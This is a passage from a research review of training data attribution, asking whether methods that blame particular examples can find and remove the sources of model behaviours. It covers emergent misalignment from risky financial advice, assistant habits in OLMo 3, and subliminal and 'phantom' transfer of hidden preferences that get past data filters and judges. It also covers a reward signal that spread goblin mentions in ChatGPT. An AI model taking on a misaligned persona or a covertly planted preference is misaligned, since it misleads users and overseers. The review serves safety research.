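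For every phenomenon and all five starting models, removing the sentences chosen by attribution score lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of those at random also lowered accuracy less. Removing the sentences chosen by attribution score for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on any other by 0.3.

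This is the strongest evidence here that influence scores can find causes that a text search or a person's idea of relevance would miss. But it concerns large groups of sentences and a skill measured over hundreds of questions, and explaining a single output is harder. The largest falls also tended to be on phenomena that the models had hardly learned, including one on which the original models were right only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dai and colleagues add that their test does not show whether the scores predict the size of an effect, and that influence functions may overlook groups of sentences that repeat each other.

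The test also took a lot of compute. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models and used about 5,700 GPU-hours, although each model had only 67 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Li and colleagues' models. They would not have had enough compute to run the same check on a much larger model.

### Whether the methods agree

If retraining takes too much compute, a developer might try several attribution methods and trust the examples on which they agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's own activations, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

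Methods from different families agreed little in their complete rankings of 1,000 training documents, and methods from the same family agreed only moderately. This pattern changed little with the model or dataset.

A further test used random pairs of documents to check whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently exceeded 75% accuracy. Among pairs from different families, only those matching a word-based method with an embedding method exceeded 65%.

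These percentages may overstate the agreement. For each output, the researchers fitted a weight to the first method's scores, and this weight could be negative. A method that ranked every pair in the opposite order to the second method would therefore count as a perfect predictor. This probably explains why influence functions and plain products of gradients predicted each other well on pairs even though their full rankings were almost unrelated.

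The researchers also read the documents that different methods treated as similar. BM25 often matched repeated instructions and stock phrases in the prompts. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by the type of response, and sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests with answers about a model's knowledge cutoff.

Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a method that needs little compute can replace one that needs more only within the same family, and they suggest combining families for a more complete view. Low agreement between families does not show which one is right. Agreement within a family is weak confirmation, because two methods that start from the same gradients can share the same error. A developer who used only cross-entropy methods on CATT could have found that several agreed and still missed the documents from which the model learned the fact.

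### What developers would use

Most of these tests assume that a developer wants to know the effect of removing one example. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care and autonomous vehicles. None had heard of training data attribution. The developers already spent much of their time on the data, and often traced faults to wrong labels, missing entries or outdated records. People who only used a model had little interest in its training data.

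The researchers then gave 31 developers a mock debugging tool and two errors to investigate, one from an app that identifies birds and one from a credit-scoring app. The developers could choose whether the tool ranked training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight. They could also choose how the tool measured the effect and how many examples it showed, up to ten.

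The developers had no clear favourite among the ways of ranking examples or measuring the effect, because their choices depended on what problem they suspected. For example, someone who suspects a wrong label wants to know the effect of correcting it, while someone who suspects there are too few pictures of a rare bird wants to know the effect of adding more. The developers did prefer seeing ten examples to seeing one, and the difference was statistically significant. Ten was the maximum, so the study doesn't show how many they would ideally want. Nguyen and colleagues also report that developers want reliable and stable explanations, which are difficult to provide when two training runs on the same data can give different results.

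The preference for groups matters because influence scores are least dependable for groups. A developer who sees ten documents that repeat the same mistake may add up their small scores and decide that the documents are harmless.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, propose judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. They would use it to find a property that useful documents share, turn that property into a rule for selecting data, and test the rule on text that was not used to find the property. Such a rule could help with other training runs, whereas a ranking of documents helps with only one.

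Evidence that a document contributed to an ability does not show that more documents like it would help now, because the model may already have learned what it can from them. An estimate of the effect of removing data does not show what would happen if a developer gave that data more weight. Even if a change to the data improves the model, the explanation that suggested the change may be wrong.

The comparison would count all computation, including the computation spent on attribution. If finding a rule took 1,000 GPU-hours, a competing method would get an extra 1,000 GPU-hours to train on more text or try more mixtures of data. Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they say their position would be refuted if, with equal total computation, rules found through attribution did not beat selection by a simple classifier or by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model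 predicts a text.

This would be a good test for a company planning its next large model. A developer with one fault to repair could find attribution worthwhile even if it failed the test, as long as removing or correcting the examples it identified repaired the fault.

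## Whether removing the blamed examples removes the behaviour

A developer can test a list of suspect training examples by retraining the model without them, which is known as counterfactual retraining. Training on less data may weaken a behaviour whichever examples are removed, so the developer should also train a control model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead. If the behaviour weakens equally in both models, removing the listed examples was no better than removing random ones.

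### Bad financial advice

Removal should work best when a behaviour has a single known source. Researchers can create such a case with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other ways. Betley and colleagues discovered this in GPT-4o in 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with other kinds of bad data and with reinforcement learning. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found features for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the behaviour most strongly. According to their explanation, the model learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and the bad examples make it do so more often.

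Models fine-tuned on the insecure code often gave incoherent answers, so later researchers wrote bad examples on other subjects, such as risky financial advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually grew as the loss on the bad examples fell. They also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, and a developer who searched only for bad answers would have missed those.

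In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee, supervised by Engels and Nanda, used the financial advice to check whether attribution methods can find a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model fine-tuned on the mixture became misaligned. They then scored all 12,000 examples with four methods, removed the 6,000 with the highest scores, and retrained.

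One method was EK-FAC, the influence approximation described earlier. A second compared the shift that fine-tuning caused in the model's activations on each training example with the shift it caused on prompts that brought out the behaviour. The other two were a probe and an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash. To measure misalignment, Rosser and Lee generated 100 answers to each of eight questions and had GPT-4o judge them.

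| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Financial examples removed | Financial examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| True source label | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

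The judge did as well as someone who knew the source of every example. EK-FAC found more of the financial examples than the activation method did, yet the model retrained after EK-FAC's removals was misaligned about twice as often. Some of the financial examples may have contributed much more to the misalignment than others, and the activation method may have been better at finding those. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

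This test was easy because half of the data was bad, and because all the bad examples were about finance while the ordinary conversations covered many subjects. A method that simply detected financial advice, whether or not it was risky, could have scored perfectly.

### The habits of an assistant

Rosser and Lee then tried the same four methods on habits with no known source. They started with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, as it stood after mid-training. This stage follows pretraining and used 100 billion tokens, concentrated on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data used for the published version, using LoRA to save computation.

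They chose seven habits that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold type and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of an issue;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning liberal on political questions;
- favouring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

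For each habit, they removed the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest, retrained, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the new model's answers to 100 questions. They repeated this with 25% removed. Except for refusal, removing the top-ranked examples was generally no better than removing random ones. The probe's apparent success with ethical frameworks came from a training run that had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and the model's scores on the other habits also stayed close to those from before fine-tuning.

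Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. This is especially surprising because fewer than 0.2% of the training examples, or about 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also tested the habit of presenting both sides by removing the judge's choices in successive batches. The habit declined, but no faster than when they removed random examples.

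They next trained the model on only one kind of data, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. Few coding problems have anything to do with politics, yet the model trained on them leaned liberal and presented both sides of an issue. Bold type and validation of feelings were less prominent than after training on the full mixture, and refusal did not increase.

Both removing and adding examples gave evidence that refusal came from particular examples. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest made the model refuse less often. When Rosser and Lee added the top quarter of those examples to the coding problems, the model began to refuse harmful requests.

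They also deleted the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type in the training text, then retrained the model. The share of answers with bold type did not fall.

A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help disputed this result. According to the reader, Rosser and Lee had removed bold type only from the coding data, and removing it from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it. The reader also found that, before fine-tuning, the model already used bold type in 69% of its answers when the questions were in chat format. The original study had reported 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after. The two studies may have used different questions, and the reader warned that the replication could contain subtle mistakes. Until somebody repeats the experiment with the same questions and data, the original result is weak evidence that editing the data doesn't work.

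### Learned in fine-tuning or before it

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failures. Nearly every fine-tuning example may contribute a little to the habits, so that no short list of examples accounts for them. Alternatively, the model may have learned the habits before fine-tuning, as part of a helpful-assistant character that almost any chat data may prompt it to adopt.

They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, whose mid-training data included an older collection of assistant responses that the developers later reused for fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 14.5% of the time, so a low score for a habit might only reflect its failure to stay in that role. Rosser and Lee therefore started its reasoning with "Okay, ", which was a common opening when it did behave like an assistant. All the habits except refusal then moved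 closer to their fine-tuned levels, and some reached them. Clear gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, which were also the habits that training on coding problems had brought out least.

Validating feelings doesn't fit this explanation well. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it to the model, but removing examples still did not work.

Some readers thought OLMo 3 was a poor test because it had already seen so much assistant data in mid-training. To address this, Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned a version from before mid-training, for four times as long. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the habits somewhat more in this version, particularly the habit of validating feelings, which supports the idea that earlier training made the habits hard to remove. However, the models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants too, so some of the reduction may come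 from poorer training.

The small fine-tune limits how far the results apply. Only 49% of the model's answers were usable, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo 3. Training on a hundred times as much data might teach habits that 25,000 examples could only bring out if the model already had them, and those habits might be easier to trace. Xiao and Aranguri did weaken a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 by removing response pairs, but those pairs had taught the model something new.

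### Concentrated and spread-out causes

A simple calculation shows why a perfect ranking can still do no better than chance. Suppose that each training example adds something to a habit and that the contributions add up. If a developer removes a set of examples, then

advantage over random removal = (share of the total contribution in the removed set) − (share of the examples removed)

If the top 10% of examples supply 90% of the contribution to a behaviour, removing them leaves 10% of it, while removing a random 10% of examples leaves 90%. The advantage over random removal is 80 percentage points. If every example contributes the same amount, removing any 10% leaves 90% and the advantage is zero, even if the attribution scores are exactly right. Rosser and Lee's result therefore does not prove that the four methods ranked the examples badly, because the behaviour may not have depended on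 a small set of examples.

Examples' contributions to a behaviour seldom add up so neatly. If 5% of the examples that cause it are enough to produce it at full strength, a filter that leaves 10% of them will appear to have failed even though it removed most of them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises a similar problem: a model may learn from just a few examples that the filter mislabelled. In the finance test, though, the 163 examples that the judge missed were too few to produce any misaligned answers.

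A behaviour's cause is most likely to be concentrated when the behaviour is new to the model and only one recognisable kind of example teaches it, as with the financial advice and with refusal in OLMo 3. The cause is likely to be spread out when nearly every example teaches the same thing, such as answering in the manner of an assistant, or when the model needs only a cue to do something it already knows. Before running attribution, a developer can check for a spread-out cause by prompting the earlier model to show the behaviour, or by training that model on data that should be unrelated to it. If the behaviour appears in either test, deleting a few examples probably won't remove it.

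### Traits that no example shows

Subliminal learning is an extreme case in which reading the training examples does not reveal what caused the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the one the teacher loved. A person or an LLM judge looking for examples about that animal would find nothing to remove.

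Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open models the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B, and it limits how complicated the change can be. The constant α sets the size of the change. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to prefer wolves. Before fine-tuning, it mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

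The rank-32 figure also depended on the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. In both training and testing, this prompt told the model that it was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Removing the prompt in testing reduced the share of answers mentioning wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait. Cloud and colleagues, however, found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. The experiments by Nief and colleagues cannot show whether it is also fragile in those models, because OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works.

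The cause can also lie in a smaller part of the data than it seems to. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier researchers found that only the numbers where teacher and student would have made different predictions carried the trait. When they excluded these numbers from the training loss, the student did not acquire the trait. Comparing two models' predictions could therefore locate a cause that people could not find by reading the data.

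*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary questions and short answers. The teacher model had a hidden preference for a country, a religion or a politician, and the researchers discarded every answer that an automated filter linked to that preference. Students from other model families still acquired it, although such transfer between families had not occurred with ordinary subliminal learning.

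The researchers next tried to remove the cause of the preference from the data. They told an LLM judge exactly what the preference was and how they had created the data, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, roughly the share that such filters flag in clean data. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of the tests when a random 10% of the examples had been removed, 56% when the examples the judge chose had been removed instead, and 44% when another model had reworded every answer.

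Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their best defences marginal, but rewording sometimes helped considerably. It cut how often the smaller GPT-4.1 mini named Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%, so wording seems to carry part of the preference. The researchers suspect that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle features of wording with particular subjects, but they have not identified those features or tested whether careful human readers would notice them.

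The preference was much easier to detect in the model than in the data. When the researchers asked the models direct questions, an LLM judge flagged something odd in every test of the altered models and in 30% of tests of an unaltered one. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

Examples that openly display a behaviour may also fail to teach it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that fine-tuning models on the web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. Draganov and colleagues found something similar when they changed a teacher's activations so that it openly expressed a preference. Its answers passed on the preference less effectively than the filtered answers, which never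 mentioned it. A complete list of the examples that display a behaviour could therefore include many that had no effect and omit many that did.

### Removing knowledge

The best evidence that removing data works comes from pretraining, and it concerns what a model knows rather than how it behaves. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in whether text related to dangerous biology had been filtered out of their training data. The filter flagged documents using a list of about 6,000 specialist terms, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

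On about 1,200 multiple-choice questions about the subject, the best filters lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing, without a notable loss of unrelated knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out improved them, but they still did noticeably worse than a model trained on all the data. When the prompt contained the necessary information, however, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

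Filtering by the list of terms alone removed about 10% of the training data, the same share that made little difference to most of the habits in OLMo 3. A model doesn't need to be trained on any particular document to tell users that their feelings are valid, but it can't answer a specialist question if its training data never covered the subject.

The amount of related text a filter removes probably matters too. Sindlinger and colleagues removed only the sentences that stated a fact, which had little effect, whereas EleutherAI removed whole documents across a field. Other developers have reported that filtering out only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively little effect on a model's abilities in those fields.

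O'Brien, who is first author on *Deep Ignorance*, says in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic has obtained results similar to that paper's, but that OpenAI's negative results are hard to reconcile with them. He wants more pretraining research to be public so that others can find out why the results differ.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained on data with dangerous knowledge filtered out learned to refuse harmful requests better than an unfiltered model did. The filtering removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This result counts against the objection that a model must know about a danger to recognise and refuse a harmful request. Earlier work found the opposite for toxic language, where models trained on less of it were harder to train to respond well to toxic requests.

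### Rewriting the examples

Deleting an example removes what it taught, but a developer may want the model to learn a different response to the same prompt. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting examples with rewriting their responses, using four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their main test was on abstention, where a model declines to answer because nobody knows the answer or the question rests on a false premise.

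They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on abstention. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. Some rewrites declined to answer and others encouraged the model to answer. Every retraining run used the same data order.

Deleting the blamed examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what EK-FAC predicted. Rewriting them changed abstention in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

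Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, this time studying how it refuses harmful requests. The table shows safety scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests, where higher is better. The influential examples are those that EK-FAC estimated to promote refusal most.

| Change to the training data | Examples chosen | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
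| None | – | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| Deleted | Influential | 0.825 | 0.784 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.806 | 0.763 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | Influential | 0.859 | 0.880 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | Random | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | Influential | 0.416 | 0.334 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | Random | 0.631 | 0.346 |

Deleting the influential examples did less damage than deleting random ones, the opposite of what a developer would expect. Rosser and Lee did reduce refusal by deletion, but they removed at least four times the share of the data. The probe and the judge also worked better for them than EK-FAC.

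Choosing which examples to rewrite by their influence helped when the new responses encouraged refusal. When the new responses discouraged refusal, choosing by influence made a difference on HarmBench. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples did nearly as much harm, so most of the effect there evidently came from the new responses.

Strengthening refusal also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which Luo and colleagues use to detect refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252. They interpret this as the model becoming too cautious. That may be right, but the score fell to the same value when they rewrote the influential examples to discourage refusal, so something other than excessive caution can also lower it.

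Rewriting responses can repair a model without identifying what caused the fault, because the new responses teach the model something the originals did not. Its success shows that the chosen prompts are useful for teaching a behaviour, but not that the original responses caused it. Wang and colleagues, in their work on the toxic persona, repaired a misaligned model more simply, by fine-tuning it on a few hundred good examples. Neither repair removes the bad examples from the original data, so another model trained on that data could develop the same fault.

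### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's account of the goblin metaphors, published in April 2026, describes how the company looked for the cause of a habit in models that millions of people were using. OpenAI first saw a clear pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so staff began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming.

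Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared the settings in which the words appeared. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, Nerdy, came with an instruction to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. If the model had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

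The instruction explained some of the playfulness, but not why goblins were becoming more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the reinforcement learning that had trained the model to adopt personalities. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare how each reward signal scored training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins and responses to the same task that didn't. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

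This comparison held the task constant, so harder or more whimsical tasks could not explain the difference. Responses that mentioned goblins might still have been more playful in other ways, and the reward might have favoured that playfulness. This hardly matters for repair, because the reward made mentions of goblins more common either way.

The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only to responses with it. OpenAI tracked both kinds through training and found that mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The reward favoured playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to write more of them. OpenAI believes that the model carried this style over to responses without the instruction, and that supervised fine-tuning on some of the model's own responses then reinforced it.

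When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal habits, while most uses of "frog" were justified.

An attribution method applied to the fine-tuning data might well have found these examples, and deleting them might have reduced the habit for a while. But the model had written them under a reward that favoured mentions of goblins, and it could have produced more for the next round of training if the reward stayed the same. That single reward was the main cause of the mentions across many examples, and a developer could find it only by examining how the training process had generated and scored the responses.

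Reinforcement learning won't always be the right place to look for the source of a behaviour. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions of the creatures fell. For later training, the company removed the reward signal that favoured these mentions and filtered out examples containing the creature words. Because it made these two changes together, it would be hard to tell how much each contributed to any improvement in a later model.

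The repair came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The new model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and employees who tried it in Codex noticed this immediately. OpenAI therefore instructed the model in Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant to the user's question, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports.
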